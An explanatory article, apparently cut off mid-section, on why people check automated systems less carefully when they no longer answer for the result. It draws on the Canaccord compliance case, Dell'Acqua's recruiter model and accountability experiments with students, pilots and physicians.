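# Human complacency when automated oversight removes people's responsibility

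## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

Automated oversight is the use of software to watch for errors, breaches or dangers that people used to look for. Banks run programs that scan payments for signs of money laundering, and aircraft carry systems that warn of a wrong altitude. People usually still read the alerts or approve the software's decisions, but psychologists have warned since the early 1980s that they often do this badly. One of several competing explanations is that people check less when they no longer have to answer for the result.

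Jose Centeno worked in compliance at Canaccord Genuity, a US broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for itself and for others). Every day, software compiled trades that might break the rules into "exception reports". Centeno's job was to review every trade in the reports assigned to him and pass anything suspicious to his manager. On May 6, 2019, he marked 25 reports of possible wash sales (trades in which the shares do not really change owner) as reviewed. The reports contained 46,024 trades. He spent an average of 8 to 18 seconds on each report, according to *Department of Enforcement v. Jose L. Centeno* (2024), a ruling by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

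The software recorded each click with a name and a time in a log that no user could alter. Anyone at the firm who opened it could have seen what Centeno was doing. By his account, nobody asked about it for years. When his supervisors did ask, in September 2021, he added a column to a spreadsheet and entered his initials beside 137 of the previous year's reports, because he wanted to keep his job. The firm dismissed him that month. In 2026 the firm itself was penalized for failing to monitor suspicious trading. The penalty was a record for a broker-dealer under the main US anti-money-laundering law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canaccord Genuity fined record US$80 million in U.S. over compliance lapses* (2026).

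The hearing panel read Centeno's brief as suggesting that the lack of oversight had made the reviews seem neither urgent nor useful. It rejected this as a defence, but it was ruling on blame, and he may still have been right about the cause. He also said that nobody had trained him, that the reports were too long for anyone to get through, and that one of them was useless. The problem extended beyond him. The SEC's *In the Matter of Canaccord Genuity LLC* (2026), a settled order from the US securities regulator, records that the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering programme did not reasonably supervise the reviewers, and that one report went unreviewed for 34 months, until March 2022, including six months after Centeno had left.

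### Terms

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. Letting a phone's autocorrect tidy a message to a friend without rereading it is not complacent, but doing the same with a job application probably is. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, whose 2010 review is the usual reference, described complacency as poorer detection of a system's malfunctions under automation than under manual control. That is easy to measure in a laboratory, but it judges people against manual work, and a person who seldom checks a nearly perfect machine may be using their time well. The definition used here therefore depends on the error rate and the stakes.

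*Automation bias* is the use of a machine's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence oneself, as when a shopper pays the total on the till without checking the receipt. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as reversing into a low post because the parking sensor did not beep. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction although better evidence was available, as when a driver follows a satnav into a river. Trained people make commission errors too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which three-quarters of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist told them to, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

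Jovchevski and colleagues separate a weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look at it and still defer to the machine. The difference matters for the claim about responsibility, because a person who doesn't expect to be questioned has a reason not to look. It is less obvious why that person would look and then ignore what they found, so the strong form points more towards excessive trust in the machine. In either form, they add, the contrary evidence has to be within practical reach, so a checker who has no time to consult it does not count as biased.

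*Accountability* is the expectation of having to explain one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. A cashier who knows that the manager will count the till at closing time is accountable for the money in it. A record that nobody reads, such as Canaccord's unalterable log, does not create that expectation. It also matters what the person has to explain. In January 2019 Centeno spent an average of 14 seconds each on 25 reports of trades made at possibly unfair prices. His supervisors then began asking for documentation, which made him accountable for the paperwork, and the paperwork improved. In September 2021 he spent an average of 13 minutes each on 27 reports of the same type, but he later admitted that he had not reviewed those either.

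Accountability can even push people to agree with a machine, as when they will face questions only for overruling it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many doubted that software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable, but preferred to use it anyway because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

A *chain of responsibility* is a series of people who must each answer for a decision or a check. In a hospital, a doctor prescribes a drug, a pharmacist checks the dose and a nurse checks the name on the patient's wristband, and each can expect questions if the patient gets the wrong medicine. Software can take over either check, but nobody can discipline it, so the chain has a gap unless a person answers for the software's work.

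### Three arrangements

In the first arrangement, a person decides with a machine's help and answers for the decision. A doctor who reads a scan with software that marks suspicious spots still signs the diagnosis. Under this arrangement, the person's responsibility can only weaken gradually, as colleagues stop asking for reasons or superiors come to accept "the computer said so" as a full answer. Officially, Centeno worked this way, with software flagging trades for him to judge.

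In practice he had slipped into the second, where a person nominally approves what the machine decides. The person still signs, but isn't expected to check the decision or isn't given time to. Jovchevski and colleagues mention Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to draw up lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved some of its targets within a few seconds. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify anything, Jovchevski and colleagues treat the resulting errors as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

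It is ambiguous whether a nominal approver has been "removed from responsibility". No one holds the approver to account in daily work, but after a disaster everyone asks who was responsible, and the approver's name is on the form. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recalls the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this position, the "moral crumple zone". Like the front of a car in a crash, the person absorbs the legal and moral impact when the whole system fails. Such a person may carry plenty of blame and have very little control. Evidence is needed to tell whether the distant prospect of blame keeps anyone watchful, and its effect may differ from that of having a manager look over ten cleared cases every Friday.

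Under the third arrangement, no person sees the case. The OCC (2026), the US agency that supervises national banks, announced an order in May involving such an arrangement. According to *In the Matter of Community Federal Savings Bank*, whose findings the bank neither admitted nor denied, software that sorted the bank's alerts closed a very high percentage of them by itself, including some that needed further review. No clerk received those alerts, so no clerk could grow complacent about them. Someone can still be responsible for the software's settings and for testing what it closes, so any complacency would be among managers and auditors. The OCC faulted the bank's internal auditor for failing to identify weaknesses in the programme.

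### The overseer and the overseen

Automating oversight can cause two different problems. The overseer may become less watchful, and the people or firms being overseen may behave worse because they expect fewer checks. For example, a factory might store chemicals more carelessly once its regulator has replaced visits with a data feed. The second problem arises only when those being overseen can notice the change and respond to it, which an autopilot cannot do when its pilot looks away.

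The two effects are easy to confuse because they meet in the same figure, the number of breaches found. That number is the product of two others:

breaches found = breaches committed × share detected

Suppose inspectors used to find 60 of the 100 breaches that firms committed each year. After the change, firms commit 150 and inspectors still find 60, or 40% of them. The published figure is the same, although both conduct and detection have worsened. A fall in the figure would be equally ambiguous, since either better conduct or poorer detection could produce it.

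The Canaccord case is evidence only about the overseer. The firm later reviewed the trading it had ignored and concluded that it had failed to file about 150 reports of suspicious activity. That figure measures what the reviewers let through. To find out whether any trader took a risk because reviewers left reports unopened, we would need to know what the traders believed about the reviewing. The FINRA panel wrote that it did not know what misconduct had escaped detection through Centeno's false entries.

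### Where the idea comes from, and its rivals

The modern discussion starts with *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about chemical plants and similar facilities, with examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and with two that automation creates: monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

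Monitoring an automated system and taking over from it are both harder than they look. Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when little is happening. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and someone must notice if the alarm itself fails. Operators will not do that well if the equipment has worked reliably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Taking over is hard because the skill it needs fades without practice. Operators are also asked to judge whether the computer is doing the job properly, even though the plant's owners installed it because it does the job better than an operator.

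Very little of this concerns lost responsibility. Bainbridge described the monitor's job as "very boring but very responsible", so her operators fail while they are still responsible. She came closest to the claim when she wrote that people who share tasks with a computer need to know which tasks it is handling, or the same problems arise as in human teams with no clear allocation of responsibility. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because operators left alone chose to switch the process to manual and do more of the job themselves.

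In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey gave a single account of complacency and automation bias, treating both as responses to overtrust in an automated system. According to a summary by Jovchevski and colleagues, the bias grows when a machine recommends a specific action instead of merely supporting the analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. The summary also lists accountability for the task as an influence, along with workload, time pressure, the perceived importance of events and individual differences. Since the standard account treats responsibility as one influence among several, anyone who blames a lapse on its absence has to rule out the others.

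| Possible cause of poor checking | How it works | What should restore checking |
|---|---|---|
| Lost accountability | The checker expects no questions about a miss | A real prospect of having to explain particular checks |
| A machine that is usually right | Looking hardly ever turns anything up | Experience of the machine failing |
| Workload | There is no time to look | Fewer cases or more checkers |
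| Boredom | Attention fades when little happens | Shorter watches, more varied work |
| Lost or missing skill | The checker looks but cannot recognise a fault | Training and regular practice |

The last column shows how to tell the causes apart. An experiment can change one of these conditions and hold the rest steady, but in a scandal they almost never change one at a time. The causes also interact, which makes their effects hard to guess. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators left most of the assignment work to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, although one would expect busy people to rely on it more.

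Even so, the details of a single case can narrow the possible explanations. Centeno's report on trades made just after the market opened typically listed more than 500 of them, and he estimated that each took 30 seconds to a minute to review. That is four to eight hours a day for one report out of five. Workload is enough to explain why he marked that report as reviewed without reading it, because he could not have finished it even if he had expected questions. But he did the same with the 25 price reports he cleared in January 2019, which averaged about seven trades each and which he could usually have checked without consulting anything else. Their length did not stop him from reading them. This does not prove that he skipped them because nobody questioned him, since a man hopelessly behind on the long reports may well stop opening the short ones.

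## Why a person who no longer answers for the result might check less

The economic reason to expect less checking when responsibility disappears is that checking takes effort, and a person who will suffer little from an error has little to gain by preventing it. Psychologists, drawing on experiments with people who share a task or expect to justify their opinions, also expect effort to drop when nobody will judge it. But they have found that making people answerable improves their thinking only under fairly narrow conditions.

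### A machine that is usually right

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate, who is either suitable or unsuitable. A machine gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and suitable candidates tend to score higher. When the machine's precision, *a*, is 1, the scores are pure noise. As *a* grows, they come closer to separating the two groups perfectly. After seeing the score, the recruiter can go along with it or spend effort *C* studying the application, which always reveals whether the candidate is suitable.

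The scores of suitable candidates follow the density *a*·*s*^(*a*−1), and those of unsuitable candidates follow the mirror image, *a*·(1−*s*)^(*a*−1). If both kinds of candidate are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a candidate with score *s* is suitable:

P = s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

P is the posterior probability that the candidate should be accepted, meaning the probability after seeing the evidence. A right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one is worth nothing, so the expected loss is P from rejecting a candidate unread and 1−P from accepting one unread. Reading the application removes this risk but lowers the recruiter's payoff by *C*, so it is worthwhile only when P lies between *C* and 1−*C*. Outside those limits, the recruiter does what the machine recommends.

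Suppose *C* = 0.1, so that studying ten applications is as burdensome as making one wrong decision. Dell’Acqua's formulas then yield the following figures.

| Precision *a* | Errors if nobody reads anything | Applications left unread | Errors among the unread | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 59% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

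When *a* = 2, the posterior equals the score and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the recruiter skips the tenth of applications that score below 0.1 and the tenth that score above 0.9. The machine gets one in twenty of these wrong, which is 1% of all applications. When *a* = 3, the recruiter skips every application that scores below 0.25 or above 0.75. The machine gets a smaller share of the skipped applications wrong, but the recruiter skips three times as many, so total errors rise by more than half.

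Errors eventually stop rising because the unread share can soon grow little further, while the machine keeps improving. With these numbers, they peak near *a* = 2.8 and return to 1% at about *a* = 4.2. A firm whose machine is right 75% of the time on its own would need one that is right about 95% of the time before the recruiter and machine together did any better. Dell’Acqua also tested the idea on professional recruiters, and those with an 85% accurate algorithm judged applications less accurately than those with a 75% accurate one.

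Dell'Acqua's proof that a better machine can lead to worse decisions doesn't depend on particular numbers. A recruiter with a useless machine reads every application and makes no mistakes, and one with a perfect machine makes none despite reading nothing. With any machine in between, the recruiter skips some applications that look safe, and the machine is wrong about a few of them, so accuracy must dip. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that reading an application reveals the truth, as Dell'Acqua acknowledges. He expects that a more realistic recruiter, who reads well but not perfectly, would produce a J-shaped accuracy curve instead of a U-shaped one. Decisions made with a useless machine would then be less accurate than those made with a perfect one, but the dip would remain.

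A second result, that distrust of the machine improves decisions, depends on the same assumption. In the model, a recruiter who believes the machine's precision is 2 when it is actually 3 skips 27% of applications instead of 59%, and overall errors drop from 1.6% to 0.1%. In practice, a distrustful person may overrule the machine when it is right, and Dell'Acqua notes that his model excludes this possibility.

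### Bearing only part of the harm

Dell'Acqua's recruiter bears the full loss from every error, so lost responsibility cannot explain the dip in accuracy. The dip would appear even if the recruiter owned the company. It is better explained by the rival account, that people check less because the machine is usually right.

To illustrate the effect of responsibility, we can add a quantity to the model that is not in Dell'Acqua's paper. Let *r* be the share of an error's consequences that falls on the checker, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Preventing an error is now worth only *r* to the checker, while checking still takes effort *C*. The checker therefore reads an application only if the posterior lies between *C*/*r* and 1−*C*/*r*.

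With *a* = 3 and *C* = 0.1, lowering *r* from 1 to 0.5 moves the limits from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.8. The share of applications the checker leaves unread rises from 59% to 74%, and the error rate rises from 1.6% to 3.7%. If *r* falls to 0.2, the limits meet at 0.5, so the checker reads nothing and the error rate is the machine's own 12.5%. The machine, the workload and the checker's skill stay the same, so the whole increase in errors comes from the change in responsibility.

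Responsibility matters much less when the machine is excellent. At *a* = 10, halving *r* raises errors only from 0.03% to 0.04%, because people were already checking very little and the machine makes few mistakes for them to catch. If the illustration is roughly right, losing accountability should do the most damage when the machine is good enough to follow but still wrong fairly often. Software that sorts alerts about suspicious payments could well be in that range, but a firm can only find out by examining what the software lets through.

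In a workplace, *r* would depend on how likely a miss is to be discovered and what then happens to the checker. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a job worth 100 units to its holder counts the same in this calculation as a certain penalty of one unit. If people weighed penalties this way, a nominal approver who could be blamed after a disaster might be as watchful as a clerk whose manager reviews a few cases every week. However, people may not weigh remote penalties so evenly, and the calculation leaves out how they think when they expect to be questioned.

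### The objection that checking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people monitor machines, objected in 2000 to calling behaviour complacent. They wrote that to do so "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

Moray and Inagaki start from the fact that an operator with several instruments cannot watch all of them at once. Checking one takes attention from the others, so there is a best rate at which to check each, depending on how often it goes wrong and how serious a miss would be. For a machine that almost never fails, that rate may be very low. An operator who keeps to it will still miss an occasional failure that happens between checks, so such a miss doesn't show that the operator was lazy or too trusting. Moray and Inagaki count reduced checking as complacency only if it falls below the best rate,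 so a researcher has to work out that rate before calling an operator complacent.

Dell'Acqua's model gives their objection a good deal of support. At *a* = 10, a firm that insisted on reading all the applications the recruiter skips would find one error in about 3,700. With *C* = 0.1, the effort of reading those 3,700 would count as much as 370 errors. Moving from *a* = 2 to *a* = 3 makes decisions less accurate, but it is still an improvement once effort counts. For 1,000 applications, the combined burden of errors and effort falls from the equivalent of 90 errors to 56. A recruiter who bears the full consequences and checks less in this way is spending time sensibly, and is not complacent in the sense used here.

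*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the optimal pattern of glances for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated, then compared it with how participants in earlier experiments had monitored. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently, which suggests that some complacency is real. In that model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in Dell'Acqua's model the best strategy is to check a better machine less. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends a good deal on how the modeller defines the task and its penalties.

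A better answer to Moray and Inagaki is to ask whose losses the optimal rate includes. When the share of the harm borne by the earlier checker with *a* = 3 drops from all of it to half, this person reads 259 of 1,000 applications instead of 406. The saving in effort is worth about 15 errors, and 21 more errors get through. Half of the harm from those extra errors, equivalent to about 11 errors, falls on the checker, who is still better off overall. The other half falls on the employer, the customers or whoever else the errors hurt, and they get nothing in return. For everyone combined, the total loss from effort and errors rises from the equivalent of 56 errors to 63.

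This checker is rational, because checking so little is the best choice for them, but also complacent, because it is too little given what is at stake for everyone. Moray and Inagaki's worry about blame still applies, since the fault may lie with the manager who set up the work so that misses have so little consequence for the checker.

Too much responsibility also wastes effort. If the checker expects to suffer twice the actual harm of an error, as a person who takes the blame for a whole system might, errors fall to 0.6%, but the checker reads so many harmless applications that the combined burden of errors and checking rises to the equivalent of 60 errors. A firm that wants to know whether its staff check enough needs to estimate how much a missed error harms outsiders as well as the firm.

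### Who should hold the decision

A firm can also choose how much authority to leave with the person. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) theorized that more machine quality may mean less effort from the person working with the machine, and vice versa. Dell'Acqua cites them for this and for the point that an algorithm's effect on managers' decisions depends on where authority lies in the organization.

The illustration with *r* shows why the location of authority might matter. Suppose a firm's machine has a precision of 3 and a clerk must approve every recommendation, but the clerk bears a fifth or less of the harm from a miss. The clerk never reads a case, and the firm pays for a signature that has no effect on the error rate. The firm could let the machine decide openly and make someone responsible for testing it, or it could give the clerk real authority over the decision and real consequences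 for getting it wrong. Either would be better than an arrangement in which the clerk's approval reassures everyone else that somebody has looked.

Dell'Acqua reports that Glaeser and colleagues (2021) found algorithms useful in restaurant inspections, but no additional benefit from more sophisticated ones. He suggests that inspectors may have contributed less to the decisions as the algorithms improved. Another possible explanation is that a simple algorithm already captured most of the useful information in the data.

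### Sharing the work with a capable partner

*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Four people carrying a sofa may each lift a little less than they could, and nobody can tell how much each person is lifting. Poor coordination explains part of the lost output in such groups, but motivation drops too. *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), which tested whether people loaf when working with a robot, summarizes the conditions that Karau and Williams identified in 1993. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems to have little value, when their partner performs well, or when their contribution is redundant.

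Someone who reviews a machine's alerts can easily meet all of these conditions. The software has already examined the case and is usually right, so the reviewer's work looks redundant. Reviewers may also doubt that the work is worth doing, as Centeno did about one of his reports at Canaccord. Like him, they may work for years without being evaluated, even though a log identifies them.

Only the evaluation condition concerns accountability. A capable partner is equivalent to a reliable machine, and either can discourage effort even in a person who expects close questioning. If people check less when a machine has gone first, the result fits both loafing theory and Dell'Acqua's model. Only an experiment that varied evaluation alone could distinguish between them.

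*Diffusion of responsibility* means feeling less responsible because another person or a machine shares the task. It differs from loafing, which is a reduction in effort, and either can occur without the other. A nurse might feel wholly responsible for a patient and still check a dose less carefully because a reliable pump has already calculated it.

Karau and Williams wrote about groups of people, and a machine may not count as a colleague. Cymek and colleagues cite research from the 1990s in which people readily treated computers as team partners. In a 2020 study that Cymek and colleagues describe, Onnasch and Panayotidis expected people to loaf even more with a robot than with a human partner, reasoning that people feel less judged by a robot and less need to justify themselves to it. That makes sense if the machine doesn't track the person's performance. But if the software reports a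 reviewer's speed and error rate to a manager every evening, working alongside it could make the reviewer feel more judged.

However, people often work harder at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present. This effect is called social facilitation, and Riether and colleagues found signs of it with robots in 2012. Competition can have a similar effect when each person's results are visible. Loafing in the strict sense requires a shared task, so a person who only works in the same room as a machine has no partner's effort to rely on. Theory alone is therefore not enough to predict how a human checker will behave next to an automated one.

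### When having to answer improves thinking

If people check less because they no longer have to answer for the result, making them accountable again should help, though much depends on how they are held accountable. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias in judgment, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock, a psychologist who ran many of the experiments, later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. For accountability to help, people need to know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision. They also need to respect the audience without knowing its views, and to feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

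*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes an experiment that shows why these conditions matter. In it, 325 people gave their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed that their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. They knew that this person was liberal, knew that the person was conservative, or knew nothing about the person's politics. Half of the 325 wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and half did so afterwards. The researchers then scored these thoughts for complexity, giving low marks to one-sided reasoning and higher marks to reasoning that weighed several sides against each other.

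People who knew their audience's views shifted their own towards them, which saved them from thinking the issue through. People who did not know the audience's views and had not yet committed to a position thought in more complex and self-critical ways, because they had to anticipate objections from any direction. Once people had committed to a position, being accountable led them to spend their effort on defending it.

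Each of these reactions has a plausible counterpart in automated oversight. A reviewer who knows that the manager wants the queue empty by five o'clock can satisfy the manager by agreeing with the software. An approver whom investigators question a year later has a strong reason to look for arguments that the approval was sound. A reviewer who expects a respected colleague to go through some of today's cases, and who cannot guess whether the colleague will think the decisions too strict or too lenient, has a reason to look at the evidence before deciding. However, the participants in 1989 were explaining political opinions, and none of them had to spot a rare fault in a stream of harmless cases. Their clearer reasoning about topics such as the death penalty is therefore limited evidence that accountability would keep a reviewer attentive through hundreds of alerts a day.

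The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. *Process accountability* means having to explain how one reached a decision, and *outcome accountability* means having to answer for whether it turned out right. A doctor might have to explain her choice of tests, or she might be judged only on whether the patient recovered. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory studies tend to favour process accountability. It has led people to search for information more thoroughly, pay closer attention and make better-calibrated probability estimates, meaning that events they rated 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. One proposed reason is that being judged on outcomes raises stress without showing people how to do better. In some studies, however, people judged on outcomes did better at tasks that required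 a holistic impression instead of step-by-step analysis.

Judging people by outcomes has another weakness in oversight work. If a reviewer clears a payment to a money launderer, the mistake may never come to light, so nobody can hold the reviewer to account. In the earlier illustration, this means *r* is small however severe the official penalty. But an employer can still examine how the reviewer handled the payment without knowing whether the payment was criminal.

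Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results carry over to real organizations, for reasons that apply strongly to compliance departments. Participants in the experiments usually did not know what their evaluators would consider a good procedure, so they had to devise one that could survive almost any challenge. Employees generally do know, because the firm has written the procedure down, and they can meet the standard by following that procedure to the letter even if it is a poor one. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. Participants who had to explain their process typically got an interview, which may have made them feel valued, while some of those judged on outcomes only got a bonus for accuracy. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability could therefore come from being treated with respect.

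Either kind of accountability can deteriorate in an organization. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts put their energy into looking rigorous. Their example for outcome accountability is the food company H. J. Heinz, where managers received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. Managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid early for services to keep earnings rising, at a cost to the company. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

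Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at distinguishing real cases from false ones. Tetlock and Mellers imagine three equally skilled analysts who watch for countries developing nuclear weapons. The evidence is often ambiguous, so all three will make errors, and the one most afraid of missing a real weapons programme will raise the alarm on the weakest evidence. A compliance reviewer who expects punishment only for missed criminals can likewise protect himself by reporting nearly every customer the software flags. He will miss fewer criminals but report more innocent people, even if he examines no case more closely. If an experiment counted only the misses, his checking would appear to have improved.

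## Experiments that make people answerable for how they use a machine

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA in the 1990s, did much of the early experimental work on accountability and automation with their colleagues. They had people manage a simulated flight with an automated aid that reported most problems but sometimes missed one or gave a wrong instruction. People also miss problems without an aid, so the researchers needed a comparison before they could attribute errors to the aid.

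### An aid that sometimes fails

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes such a comparison with 80 students. Each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and displayed the response to make. Skitka told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

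The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without one missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times out of six on average, and 23% followed them every time.

The students with the aid still did better overall. Subtracting their results on the 88 ordinary events from the total gives their results on the twelve that the aid got wrong.

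| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid increased correct responses by about 11 where it worked and reduced them by about 6 where it failed. It was worth having if all errors did equal harm, but not if an error on one of the twelve did more than about 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary one. Fraud software could do more harm than good in this way, since the payments it misses may be the ones clever criminals have disguised.

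Workload and boredom do not explain the missed events very well, because both groups did the same tasks for the same length of time, found them equally difficult and reported equal effort. The students with the aid also did not think it was infallible. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

After the flights, Skitka asked these students how strongly they agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more errors. The correlation was .44 for omission errors and .66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both figures are imprecise because the analysis included only 39 students. The 95% confidence intervals run from about .14 to .66 for omission errors and from .44 to .81 for commission errors.

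The correlations fit the claim that people check less when they feel less responsible, but don't establish it. The students answered after the flights, so those who had ignored the gauges may just have been describing what they had done. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors (.44 and .59), and those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer (−.35 and −.44). Off-loading responsibility may therefore have been only one part of trusting the aid.

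The wording of the question is also a problem, because off-loading responsibility for a gauge could mean only letting the aid watch it. A student could do that and still expect blame for a miss. Skitka did not vary whether the students would have to explain themselves, so the gap between 2.44 and 0.18 is an effect of having the aid and is not direct evidence about accountability.

### Students and professional pilots

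Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability, again with students, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins reviews this work in a master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (2019), and reports that both omission and commission errors fell.

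This is the best early evidence that accountability causes people to check, because the researchers decided who would be accountable. It also matters that the students were held accountable for things that checking improves, whereas Centeno's supervisors had held him accountable for his paperwork.

In Wilkins's quotation, the 2000 paper describes accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways. If this were a definition, it would assume the expected result, because any arrangement that failed to make people attend to more information would not count as accountability.

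Professional pilots did not respond as the students had. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment with pilots of aircraft that have computer displays in place of most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers varied how accountable the pilots were, but this made no significant difference to their performance. However, the pilots who said they felt more accountable checked the automation more.

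The group had already reported a similar pattern in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), a summary of one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. The summary groups people, even the students, by how accountable they said they felt, so it has much the same weakness as Skitka's correlations. A careful person may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without either causing the other. In 1998, the researchers also made this comparison only after the difference they had planned to test failed to appear, and patterns found this way are more likely to be due to chance.

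One possible way to reconcile the pilots' results with the students' is that the pilots may have had little room to become more accountable. Airline pilots can lose their licence, and in a real aircraft their life, so having to explain a simulated flight to a researcher adds little. Students who take part for course credit start with almost no accountability. If so, accountability does make people check more, but with diminishing returns, and removing it from pilots would do harm even though adding more didn't help.

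The other possibility is that checking depends on a person's own standards, which an experimenter cannot change in a single session. Imposed accountability would then help only people who adopt it as their own standard, and removing it might make little difference to a conscientious professional. The pilot experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the experimenters could not remove the accountability that the pilots already felt.

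Like the pilots, Centeno answered to an industry body that could end his career, and it eventually disciplined him. Day to day, though, he was more like a student who had not been told to expect questions. The student experiment is the better guide to his case if accountability works mainly by making people expect questions about a particular piece of work. If belonging to a regulated profession is enough to keep people alert, the pilots are the better guide, but his behaviour is then harder to explain.

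### Poor aids and written reminders

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Shah and Bliss concluded that accountability may protect people against an unreliable aid.

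That is plausible, since a worse aid gives an attentive person more mistakes to catch. But with 52 students split across four combinations of aid and accountability, each group had only about 13 people, and chance can easily hide a difference in groups that small. An aid that is wrong two times in five is also much less dependable than the machines that worried Bainbridge.

An experiment on hiring had a less encouraging result. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as human resources staff. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated their suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognize the academic title "Magister". Participants could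 find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages, and the software recorded how many pages they opened, how often they clicked and how long they stayed.

Everyone read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Kupfer and colleagues expected both texts to increase checking, the second partly because accountability had worked for Skitka's students. The warning about errors increased checking, but the text about responsibility did not.

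Both texts told people to verify the dashboard, so the difference probably came from the reason each one gave. Hearing that a machine makes mistakes gave people grounds to think that checking would find some. This favours the explanation that people stop checking because the machine seems right, over the explanation that they stop because they do not feel responsible.

This experiment is too weak to show that accountability does not work. The participants read a paragraph of law on a printed sheet and expected some questions from a researcher who could neither promote nor dismiss them, which barely meets the definition of accountability used here. The groups were also small. If each of the three had 31 members, a comparison of two of them would detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly typical effect size in psychology, only about a third of the time.

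Still, many employees are given a paragraph of this sort. A firm that displays "you remain responsible for the final decision" above each recommendation uses much the same treatment that Kupfer and colleagues tested, and has little reason to expect more checking as a result.

### Dividing responsibility between doctors and developers

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several ways of dividing responsibility on licensed physicians. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed their attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases online. After giving each diagnosis, they saw the diagnosis and reasoning of the AI model GPT-5.2 and could revise their own answer if the two disagreed.

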